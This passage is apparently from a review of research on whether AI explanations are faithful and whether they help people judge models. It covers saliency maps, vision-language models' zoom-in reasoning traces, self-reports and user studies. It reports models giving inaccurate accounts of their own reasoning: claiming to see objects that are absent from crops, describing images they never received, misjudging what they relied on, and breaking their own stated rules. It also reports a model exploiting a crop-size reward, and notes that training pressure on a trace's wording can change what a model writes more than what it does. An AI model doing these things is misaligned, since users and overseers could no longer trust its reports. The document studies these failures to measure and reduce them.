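An easier approach is to fit the explanation method to people and leave the model unchanged. This sometimes produces plausible but unfaithful explanations. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Grad-CAM with eight adjustable numbers that control how much positive and negative values count and how much to blur the result. The researchers tuned these numbers until the maps resembled records of where people had looked.

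For two image classifiers, the tuning used eye-tracking data that Qi and colleagues had collected from people naming and explaining pictures. It made the maps more plausible, with a correlation above 0.7 with where people looked while explaining. In most comparisons it also made them slightly less faithful, which was predictable because the gaze maps had done worse than Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion tests. The classifiers seem to have relied on partly different evidence than people did, so maps that looked more human described the classifiers less accurately.

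The results were different for object detectors, which find and label every object in a scene. The researchers recorded where people looked as they searched for vehicles in driving scenes, and treated the gaze maps as explanations of two detectors. In most comparisons, the gaze maps were more faithful than the existing saliency maps, even though the people knew nothing about how the detectors worked. With one detector, Yolo-v5s, tuning raised the correlation with gaze from 0.36 to 0.69 and the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.084, and also improved the deletion score.

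Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors use similar features, and that the existing maps described those features badly. If so, the apparent conflict between plausibility and faithfulness in this case came from a poor explanation method. The learned settings also transferred to 5,000 pictures of everyday objects, where they scored 0.133 on insertion, compared with 0.109 for ordinary Grad-CAM.

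However, most of the improvement came from blurring. With Yolo-v5s, blurring alone raised the correlation with gaze to 0.67 and the insertion score to 0.081. With the second detector, blurring alone gave a slightly better insertion score than the full method. The original maps were scattered and full of gaps, so blurring may have helped mainly by making the insertion test restore connected pieces of a vehicle instead of isolated specks. People's gaze showed how much blur to use, but a developer might have found a similar setting without gaze data by optimising the faithfulness score directly.

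## Whether a model's written and visual reasoning steps show what it used

A reasoning trace from a vision-language model can look like the ideal explanation. It goes step by step from question to conclusion, uses ordinary words, and may show a crop of the image beside the text that discusses it. When asked what colour a cart is in a crowded street scene, a model might locate the cart, zoom in on it, describe it as red and answer "red". Radiologists explain X-rays to each other in much the same order.

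Steps that look like reasoning don't prove how the model reached its answer, because training can teach a model the form alone. Compositional systems pass each result to the next module, but a vision-language model still has the question and the whole picture when it answers, so it can ignore its own steps. It can also use them, since it generates each piece of text from everything before it. Researchers can test whether the model used a step by changing that step and seeing whether the answer changes.

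### Changing the words and changing the crops

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran this test on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that had learned to zoom in through reinforcement learning. The questions came from V* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which uses 4K and 8K images. The researchers counted only the cases in which the model zoomed in, and defined two measures:

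- **Textual effect:** accuracy with altered text and the original crops, minus accuracy with nothing altered.
- **Visual effect:** accuracy with altered crops and the original text, minus accuracy with nothing altered.

The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to insert one mistake into the text and keep it consistent throughout, for example by changing every mention of a red cart to a green one. They altered a crop by randomly moving and resizing its box until the area it shared with the original box was less than a tenth of the area the two covered together. The model being tested then answered from the altered trace.

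| Model and benchmark | Textual effect (points) | Visual effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All the textual effects in the table are statistically significant and none of the visual effects are. The answers clearly followed the text more than the crops, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the planted mistake in the text always supported one of the wrong options, while a misplaced crop usually didn't support any particular option. A fairer comparison for text about a green cart would have been a crop showing a green cart.

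The text also stayed the same when the crop changed. If the text already described the cart as red, the model could repeat that, even if it had first learned the colour from the crop. The visual effect therefore does not include any influence the crop had on the text.

### Whether the crops contain the evidence

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to assess what the crops showed. They counted a crop as relevant if GPT-4o judged that it supported the model's answer. They counted the crops as sufficient if GPT-4o answered the question correctly from the crops alone.

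Pixel-Reasoner answered 87% of V* Bench questions correctly, but its crops were sufficient in only 41% of cases. It must often have used information from elsewhere, most likely the full image.

The researchers blame the training reward, which encouraged zooming without checking whether the crop was any use. They proposed adding a bonus:

bonus = α × s × m

The bonus is α × s × m, with α set to 0.5. The factor s is 1 if a judge can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise, so insufficient crops get no bonus, however small they are. The factor m is the average cropped area across several attempts at the same question, divided by the cropped area in this attempt. If the crops are sufficient and half the average size, the bonus is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. Without m, the model learned to submit very large crops, sometimes the entire picture.

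They trained a new model with this bonus, mostly following Pixel-Reasoner's procedure. The table shows the share of cases that passed each check.

| | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, V* Bench | 50% | 26% | 61% |
| Sufficient, V* Bench | 59% | 41% | 76% |
| Relevant, HR-Bench 8K | 24% | 22% | 29% |
| Sufficient, HR-Bench 8K | 26% | 34% | 45% |

The crops clearly became better evidence, but it is less clear that the model came to depend on them. On V* Bench, the visual effect grew from −1.64 points with Pixel-Reasoner to −3.66 with the new model, and this was the only benchmark where the new model's overall visual effect was significant. The textual effect grew by a similar proportion, from −8.20 to −17.80, so misleading text still had about five times the effect of misplaced crops.

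Human checks largely supported GPT-4o's judgements. People who reviewed the same V* Bench traces agreed with it about 90% of the time on both questions, and they also rated the new model highest. A different model supplied the judgements during training, so the new model is less likely to have merely learned GPT-4o's quirks. Agreement was lower for questions about how several objects relate, and the exact percentages varied with the judge and its instructions.

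More seriously, even human judges can tell only whether a crop contains enough evidence for an answer, not whether the model used that evidence. A crop of a hazy lung could be enough to support "pneumonia" even if the model had relied on a metal marker elsewhere in the X-ray. And if a model's answer is fixed before it receives the crop, the crop can't be the reason for that answer, however much evidence it contains.

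### Letting the model react to a wrong crop

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the picture. They did this while the model was still reasoning, so the later text could change too. The table shows the results on V* Bench for all six open models they tested.

| Model | Accuracy with real crops | Accuracy with random crops | Runs that hit the limit on zooming (random crops) |
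|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with real ones, which answers the objection that the fixed text had hidden the crops' influence. Pixel-Reasoner's score fell only slightly on this benchmark but dropped 15.1 points on another, so it sometimes depends on its crops.

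The last three models, by contrast, often wrote that the crop did not match the request. They kept asking for new crops until they reached the limit, frequently without giving an answer. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy recovered only partly, probably because the models lacked the evidence in the real crops, although the repeated failures may also have disrupted their reasoning.

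The researchers then measured what single crops contributed. They paused a trace and calculated the gap between the probabilities of the correct option and the most likely wrong one, then compared the gap after the real crop with the gap after a random crop. For DeepEyes, the two gaps differed by less than 0.01 in 81% of cases. Its gap grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so zooming itself seems to have mattered much more than what the crop showed.

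With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop's content made almost no difference in 56% of cases, often because the correct option was already far ahead. In 64% of cases, it led by more than 0.95 before the crop was added. In the remaining cases, the real crop widened the gap by an average of 0.55 more than a random one did. The same model can therefore produce some traces in which the crop barely matters and others in which it is decisive, and a reader has no obvious way to tell them apart.

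### Describing things that are not in the crop

A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe the images in its own trace. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* describes a test in which researchers replaced a model's first crop with one that either did or did not contain the object it was looking for, then read the model's next sentences. When the object was missing, DeepEyes still reported seeing it 98.8% of the time, and Pixel-Reasoner 56.9%.

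CodeV, a model whose training rewarded it for zooming in on the right region, had the opposite fault. For 87.9% of the crops that contained the object, it wrote that the object wasn't visible. Training a model to zoom in on the right region evidently doesn't ensure that it will describe the region correctly.

The researchers repeated DeepEyes's training to see how this behavior developed. The model's accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of falsely reporting that it saw the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that many training questions could be answered from the full picture. If so, a model that ignored its crops could still be rewarded for correct answers, and nothing would discourage the false descriptions.

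To test this idea, they trained a model on questions it answered more accurately when given the correct crop, and updated the set of questions as the model improved. For 94.5% of the replaced crops, the trained model correctly reported whether the object was present. When it chose its own crops, it still reported seeing the object in 18.2% of those that missed it. The result supports their explanation, but the new training set also included pictures in which the crucial object was hidden and the correct response was that the question had no answer. Those pictures may account for some of the improvement.

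### Frontier models

Most of these tests used small open models. The evidence on the leading closed models comes from different kinds of experiment.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models about images without supplying any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy with the images removed. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between the reasoning traces that models wrote without images and those they wrote with them.

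They also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat both the frontier models and the average radiologist on new questions from the same benchmark.

A detailed visual description in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model used an image, or even had one. Accuracy was still higher with images, and some of the accuracy without them would come from lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers, so the experiment doesn't show that models ignore the images they receive.

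*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff et al., 2026) tested whether models follow their own stated rules. Each model gave a threshold for how much of an object must be coloured before it counts as that colour, and also named the colour of partly coloured line drawings. In one case, GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50%, described an apple as mostly white, and still called it red. It broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical colour. It could estimate the coloured share accurately when asked, so errors in perception do not explain the violations.

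The models followed their rules less often for familiar objects in their usual colours than for plain shapes, even when the drawings contained similar amounts of colour. The difference was 32.4 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B (a small open model), 24.6 for GPT-5 and 5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 173 people who did a similar task showed no clear difference.

Nemitz and colleagues are generous in concluding that people, unlike models, follow their own rules. People who stated a rule first set an average threshold of 60% but applied one of about 33%. When a drawing was half coloured, people followed their stated rule only about 30% of the time. They look consistent only if the researchers infer the threshold from the answers themselves. The safer conclusion is that recognising an object pulled the models, but not people, away from their rules.

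Frontier models' written reasons, like those of small models, can fail to determine their answers. The finding that crops hardly matter does not hold for all open models, so whether it applies to a closed model that crops images has to be tested on that model.

### Asking a model what it relied on

A user could ask the model whether the image mattered to its answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) checked such self-reports in ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

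In one task, a model received a film's plot summary without its poster. It listed the film's genres, predicted the list it would give if it also had the poster, and stated whether the summary alone was enough to determine the genres. The researchers then gave it both and compared the new answer with the prediction. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with the poster. Two other tasks presented the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture, and a fourth split a car's six camera views into two halves.

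| Task | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Odd and even functions | 0% | 7.4% |
| Flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

These are medians across the models and the two starting inputs. Of the 80 combinations of model, task and starting input, 78 had more changes than the model predicted, and the other two had no changes.

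Part of this gap comes from the way the researchers asked. If there is a 30% chance that the poster will leave the genres unchanged, and the other 70% is spread over dozens of different lists, the best single guess is "no change", even though a change is likely. The film task also counted even one extra genre as a new answer. In the open models, just asking for the self-report altered more than half of the genre lists. But a large gap remained when the researchers used the same style of prompt before and after.

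The models' statements about whether they had enough information avoid the guessing problem, but they were also unreliable. For the typical model, warnings of insufficient information preceded only 13.9% of the changes in its answers about film genres. These warnings were also barely informative, because the answer changed after 77.6% of them, compared with 70.1% of the time overall. The warnings were much more informative on the driving questions, though there were only 55 of these. The typical model's answer changed after every warning, compared with 28.7% of the time overall, and warnings preceded 58.6% of the changes.

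When models had both inputs, they also overstated how often the plot alone would have produced their answer. They indicated this for 48.8% of films, while the true figure was 25.5%.

The most favourable result was on locating the evidence. Annotators had marked the camera view that contained the answer to each driving question. When a model's report singled out one half of the cameras, that half included the marked view 97.3% of the time. The researchers' own method, which picked the half that reproduced the model's answer, was right 86.9% of the time. But as Javadov and colleagues point out, a model can identify the right evidence without having relied on it.

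Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, found a similar weakness in a medical setting. One model used measurements from brain scans and other tests to predict whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Separate language models then turned its output into reports for clinicians. When a test was missing, the reports sometimes included claims about whether having it would change the prediction. Claims written by open models were right only 27–41% of the time and usually exaggerated the value of the missing test. A proprietary model tended to treat the available evidence as enough, which is the opposite bias and the one that Javadov and colleagues found.

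These writers were describing another model and had no information about what it would do with the missing test. Kamalov therefore restored the test results, reran the prediction and had the writers correct their claims. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for the proprietary one. A real patient's missing result can't be restored, but software could try a range of possible values and report the resulting predictions.

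### Explanations that help predict behaviour

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion about models' accounts of themselves. They tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven sets of written cases. A typical question described a patient and asked whether they had heart disease.

The model answered and explained its answer. An observer then saw the case, the answer and a second case that differed in at most two details, and predicted the model's answer to the second. The observer made one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases and five observers, all of them language models. They scored the explanations with this formula:

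gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, errors fall from 20% to 14%, so the gain is 30%. Every model's explanations helped. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

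An explanation can improve predictions without describing the model's reasoning, since any sensible account of the case might help. The researchers tested this by substituting an explanation from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently but only slightly better. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Across the five families, borrowed explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit. The small remaining advantage is evidence that models have some information about themselves, but most of the benefit didn't depend on it.

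These results are compatible with the failures on images, because explanations can be informative on average and still be wrong about a particular input. The written cases also consisted of a few named facts, such as age and type of chest pain, whereas an image contains patterns that nobody has named. Mayne and colleagues did not test images or human observers, so the same gains may not apply to a person reading a trace about a photograph.

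### Traces that help models and traces that people can follow

The reasoning traces that work best for training a model may not be the ones people find clearest. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small language models on text questions about which events overlapped in time. They compared four kinds of trace: the original output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of that output, explanations written afterwards, and short correct derivations produced by a program.

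The original R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program's correct derivations were among the worst for training. People ranked the traces in almost the reverse order. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind of trace on a scale from 1 to 5, using five examples.

| Statement or question | R1 traces | Program's derivations |
|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.84 |
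| The reasoning is consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.31 |

The paper counts the second statement as a rating of faithfulness, but agreement with the given facts is not faithfulness in the sense used here. The raters could not see what had produced the answer.

The experiment shows that a developer who chooses training traces to improve a model's accuracy can't assume people will find them readable. It doesn't show that confusing traces are good for models, because R1's traces may have helped by being long and giving the models more to learn from. The experiment used only text questions and four small models, so the result may not extend to traces that include images.

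Summaries are an obvious compromise, and people rated summaries of R1's traces far above the originals. But a summary can omit a step that decided the answer, so its faithfulness must be tested separately. Rewarding the model for a more readable trace is risky for a different reason, because pressure on the wording can change what a model writes more than what it does, as happened with Gemini 4 Argon.

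## Whether the explanations people prefer help them judge a model

People can rate an explanation highly and still be unable to tell when the model is wrong. Researchers who test explanations on people have measured four things, sometimes under the same name. Liking is how good people think an explanation is. Recognition is whether they can tell what a picture shows from the part an explanation highlights. Prediction, or simulatability, is whether they can tell what the model will output. Catching errors is whether they notice that an output is wrong.

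In the invented X-ray example, the classifier's pneumonia score depended on a metal marker. Suppose doctors see a map that highlights the lung instead.

| What a study measures | What it asks | How the lung map would do |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Is this a good explanation? | Well, because doctors expect it |
| Recognition | What does the highlighted part show? | Well, because it is plainly a lung |
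| Prediction | What will the classifier output? | Badly, if the hospital has cropped out the marker |
| Catching errors | Is this output wrong? | Badly, because nothing looks suspicious |

An accurate map of the marker would probably do badly on liking and recognition, and better on the other two.

### What people like

The largest collection of ratings comes from PASTA, a benchmark that Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues present in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. It covers 20 explanation methods, some that produce saliency maps and others that list concepts. People rated whether each explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of any background could understand it. They also answered two questions about how much the explanation changed when the researchers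 altered the picture.

People preferred saliency maps to concept explanations on every question except one of the two about altered pictures. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that a picture may take less effort to read than a list of concepts, but they did not test this. The benchmark's 633,000 or so ratings all came from 24 people, roughly 26,000 each, so it records in detail what a small group liked. The question about how people would explain the label themselves is close to a definition of plausibility. None of the six questions asked anyone to predict an output or find a mistake.

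The researchers then trained a network to predict the ratings, so that developers could score new explanations without recruiting anyone. The network receives only the label and the explanation, either as a heat map laid over the picture or as a sentence about concepts, and nothing from inside the classifier. If two classifiers gave the same label and the same map for a picture, their explanations would get the same score, even if only one classifier had used the highlighted region.

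The score is also only a rough guide to what people like. Its best versions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the most common rating when people judged whether an explanation matched their own and whether they could trust it, and roughly 0.2 on the other four questions. A single annotator's ratings had correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 with the most common rating, but this comparison favours the annotators because their own ratings probably helped determine the most common one.

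One experiment shows what happens when a method pursues the score. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed how RISE weights its random masks, from the label's probability alone to

weight = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × label probability

This is ordinary RISE when λ is 0, and the classifier's behaviour has no influence on the map when λ is 1. At 1, the maps began to highlight regions that had not mattered and to leave out others. For one picture of a building, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. For a second picture, faithfulness barely changed. Two pictures can't establish how large the loss usually is, but nothing in the formula prevents it.

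The score is more useful for spotting maps that are hard to read. For some methods, it fell as the classifiers grew larger, and the researchers suspect stray marks in the background caused the drop. A developer could use the score to choose between two ways of displaying a map already tested for faithfulness.

### Recognising what a picture shows

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) describes a method that divides a picture into nested shapes instead of pixels or square patches. It hides different combinations of shapes behind grey, records how the label's score changes, and estimates how much each shape contributes to the score. It also classifies the shapes by size and geometry, so it can show, for example, that a large elongated structure supported the label.

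They tested it on 43 people in 976 trials. In one task, people saw a picture masked according to an explanation and had to name the object. In another, they saw several explanations side by side and chose the most interpretable.

| Method | Correctly named the object | Chosen as most interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT (an earlier method based on regions) | 85.6% | 24.6% |

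People chose MorphoSHAP about four times as often as Grad-CAM, but it was no better at helping them name the object. Preference here is therefore weak evidence even of how well an explanation helps people recognize an object. MorphoSHAP did have the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds.

Prabhakaran and colleagues call the naming task "forward simulation", but participants were identifying the object, not predicting the model's output. The two answers differ whenever the classifier is wrong, and they can differ even when it is right. If a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, an accurate mask would leave a patch of snow, and nobody could name the animal. An inaccurate mask that exposed the wolf's face would get full marks. A method also scores better on this task if it reveals more of the picture, whatever the classifier used.

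Recognition tests can still show how useful a highlighted region is as evidence. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, gave people and a network the same fragments to classify. They used 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but 5% of each. The visible part came from one of four sources:

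- where an earlier group of people had looked while classifying the picture
- the area that those people had outlined as most relevant
- a Grad-CAM map of the network
- a map of the same network by XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of a picture

In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 people saw a label and then a fragment, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels were always close alternatives, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The network had to classify the fragments without being given a label, and its answer is marked right in the table if the correct label was among its five most likely out of 365. These are the results for lighthouses and windmills.

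| Source of the visible part | People's errors | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 35% |
| What people outlined | 4.2% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% |

People and the network both did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on these objects. The order reversed for the other scenes. On offices and dining rooms, people made errors on 6.0% of Grad-CAM fragments and 16.2% of XRAI fragments. Grad-CAM often showed the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI showed a chair seat or a dark computer screen that was hard to identify. The network could not classify any indoor fragments of this size. On deserts and wheat fields, it did slightly better with Grad-CAM, by only three pictures out of 20.

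Results for participants and the network diverged on the fragments that people had made. Participants found outlines and gaze fragments about equally easy, but the network did far better with outlines. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered blobs in the gaze fragments hurt the network's performance but did not trouble people. Deletion tests can mislead for the same reason.

The outlines, drawn by people who knew nothing about how the network worked, also gave it better evidence for these objects than either explanation of the network did. A fragment can therefore be easy for both people and the network to classify without showing what the network relied on in the full picture.

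Liking and recognition agreed more closely in this study than in the test of MorphoSHAP. Thirty-two of the participants rated how well each fragment depicted its label, from 1 to 10. They gave Grad-CAM 6.7 and XRAI 8.6 for objects, but Grad-CAM 7.2 and XRAI 4.5 for indoor scenes. Their ratings may have tracked recognition because rating how well a fragment depicts its label is nearly the same as rating how recognizable it is. The researchers note that they can't say whether the maps would help anyone in practice, because people classify a complete photograph more easily than any fragment of it.

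### Predicting the output from a scorecard

An explanation can give people a rule to apply to new pictures. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) turns one decision of a vision transformer, such as whether a picture shows a school bus, into a scorecard. The method finds kinds of region that recur across pictures. For the bus, these include roof signs, rows of windows, yellow panels, wheels, dark glass and the road. Each kind earns points if it covers enough of the picture, and a total of 5 or more means "yes". One bus earned 14 points, and an ambulance earned 2 for its wheels.

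The scorecard imitates the network but does not describe its computation. Across 20 randomly chosen classes, the two agreed 98.4% of the time, giving equal weight to pictures the network accepted and pictures it rejected. But most of the rejected pictures were easy to reject. When the pictures came from the five classes most similar to the target, the scorecards rejected only 62% of those the network rejected.

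The researchers gave 30 people scorecards for a prairie chicken, a beagle and a school bus, without naming the objects. For each scorecard, participants studied six solved examples and then predicted the network's answer for eight new photographs.

| Type of photograph | Network's answer | People who predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| The target object (9 photos) | Yes | 79.3% |
| Look-alike that the network accepts (3) | Yes | 63.3% |
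| Look-alike that only the scorecard accepts (3) | No | 30.0% |
| Look-alike that both reject (6) | No | 53.3% |
| Another object of the same kind that both reject (3) | No | 45.6% |

People correctly predicted 60.4% of the network's answers. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect use of the scorecards would give 87.5%. They did worst on the three photographs where the scorecard was wrong about the network, and Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that they followed the scorecard. Part of the effect came from a general tendency to answer "yes", which people did for 65% of all the photographs. But they answered "yes" to 70% of the look-alikes that only the scorecard accepted, compared with about 49% of the photographs that both the scorecard and the network rejected, so the scorecard, or the features it counts, probably influenced them.

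People can thus learn a readable approximation's mistakes along with the rest of it. Someone who learned the beagle scorecard perfectly would be confidently wrong about the network on the pictures where the two disagree, which are likely to be pictures of similar dogs. Even an explanation that agrees closely with a model on average can mislead a user who mostly deals with hard cases.

The experiment can't show how much the scorecards helped, because everyone received one. A person could also have ignored the points, worked out from the solved examples that the target was a school bus, and answered "yes" only to school buses. On these photographs, that strategy would also score 87.5%. Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how often they were right (0.07).

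### Predicting the output from parts that were really used

A different approach is to change the network so that its explanation has to be accurate. Some classifiers identify a bird by comparing its parts with learned examples, and report how much each part contributed. But a vision transformer mixes information from across the picture, so the evidence it credits to a wing may come from the head or the background. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested this by covering each part with a flat colour. Five earlier classifiers still credited the hidden parts with 66–86% of their original evidence.

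Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately, without access to the rest of the picture. It computes its output by adding up evidence from single parts and pairs of parts, so the contributions it reports are the ones that determined the result. These contributions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing each part, compared with at most 0.34 for rival methods. On a standard collection of bird photographs, isolating the parts reduced accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.9%.

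Tomczyk and colleagues then ran a pilot study with 33 people. Participants saw a photograph of a bird with four explanations, each presenting the evidence for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. Their choice matched the model's output in 51.5% of trials with IsoPartFormer and 38.4% with Grad-CAM. For two earlier part-based classifiers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer, the rates were 46.5% and 33.3%. Guessing would give 25%.

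This is encouraging for explanations that are faithful by design, but it is weak evidence that faithfulness made the difference. Each figure comes from 99 trials, so the lead over ProtoViT is five answers, and the researchers report no significance test for prediction. The explanations also looked different, since IsoPartFormer's showed matching parts in an example photograph with a percentage for each, while Grad-CAM's were heat maps. Participants were trying to identify the bird and were not asked to predict the model's output. The researchers compared their answers with that output afterwards.

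### Catching the model's errors

Earlier studies gave little reason to expect saliency maps to help people notice mistakes. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that people classified images no better with maps than without, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant regions. Colin and colleagues (2022) found that maps helped people detect a network's biases and work out what it relied on, but not understand its failures. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to judge whether outputs were correct and to pick the correct output from several explanations. Participants tended to believe the explanations even when the outputs were wrong.

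In the medical study most relevant to the X-ray example, Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) showed clinicians the outputs of diagnostic models, some of them deliberately biased, with or without image explanations. The biased models made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. Some explanations highlighted regions unrelated to the disease, so clinicians could in principle have used them to notice the bias.

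The pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues adapted both tasks from *HIVE*, so it allows a rare comparison of prediction and error-catching with the same explanations and the same people. In the second task, participants saw one explanation, without the species name, and judged whether the model had identified the species correctly. The accuracy figures below weight the model's right and wrong outputs equally, so guessing would score 50%.

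| Explanation | Choice matched the model's output | Accuracy at judging right from wrong | Wrong outputs noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 51.5% | 53.4% | 40.8% |
| ProtoViT | 46.5% | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.4% | 64.6% | 57.1% |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3% | 50.8% | 24.0% |

IsoPartFormer was the best for prediction, but people who saw its explanations were hardly better than chance at telling right outputs from wrong ones (95% interval 44% to 63%). People who saw Grad-CAM's explanations were clearly better than chance (56% to 73%). The two intervals overlap, so the order could change in a larger study.

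One possible reason for the difference is that a heat map can visibly miss the bird. In the experiment by Yang, Folke and Shafto, maps likewise helped people predict mistakes when the maps looked wrong for the obvious label. IsoPartFormer always shows parts of the bird next to similar parts of another bird, which may look orderly even when the species is wrong. If so, the error would be hard to see even with a faithful explanation, because the model drew the wrong conclusion from sensible evidence, and someone who doesn't know the species has no way to notice that.

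Measuring only how often people accept a model's correct outputs can make trust look like good judgement. People accepted 77.6% of PDiscoFormer's correct outputs, the highest rate of the four, but they also accepted 76% of its wrong ones.

Vision-language models raise the same problem when users can't check the picture. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people judged answers by LLaVA, an open model, without seeing the images. They received information in three stages, and the researchers tested several ways of adding scores for the quality of the model's explanations. The share of "unsure" judgements fell from 63–86% after the first stage, depending on the version, to 4–10% after the last. Yet accuracy among people who committed to a judgement was 55–67% after the first stage and 60–64% after the last.

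In one version, this means that correct judgements rose from about 23% of all cases to 60%, while wrong ones rose from about 11% to 35%. The added information was of some use, because the people who were unsure at first did better than a coin toss even though they may have had harder cases. But it reduced their doubts much more than it improved their accuracy. Someone who acts only when sure could therefore act on more wrong answers than before.

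The recent studies can't be used to rank explanation methods because their tasks differ too much. Apart from the one on LLaVA, they tested between 24 and 43 people each, mostly on objects such as birds, buses and windmills, and none measured all four abilities on the same explanations. But they give developers reason not to substitute one measure for another. People strongly preferred MorphoSHAP to Grad-CAM but did not recognise more from it, and in the bird study, the explanations that best matched the model's outputs did not reveal its mistakes. A hospital that wants doctors to catch a classifier's errors needs to show doctors some errors and count how many they catch.

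### How often researchers test explanations on people

Such tests are uncommon, but probably not as rare as a widely repeated figure suggests. Tomczyk and colleagues write that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. The figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications, and searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They read the 253 papers that matched and found that 128, or 0.7% of the full set, had tested explanations on people.

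The researchers counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human test without reading them, because their titles and abstracts did not match the search terms. Those terms did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such a test. The search would have missed the human studies of MorphoSHAP, AtomEx and IsoPartFormer. Of those three papers, only the MorphoSHAP paper mentions its study in the abstract, as "a user study".

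The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten human tests, the true figure would be only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated explanations with users. Those papers were a more selective group, so the share across the whole field could well be lower. Either way, most new explanation methods are published without evidence that they help anyone.

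Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also found many studies that only asked whether people thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. These studies measure whether people like the method, under conditions that favor it.
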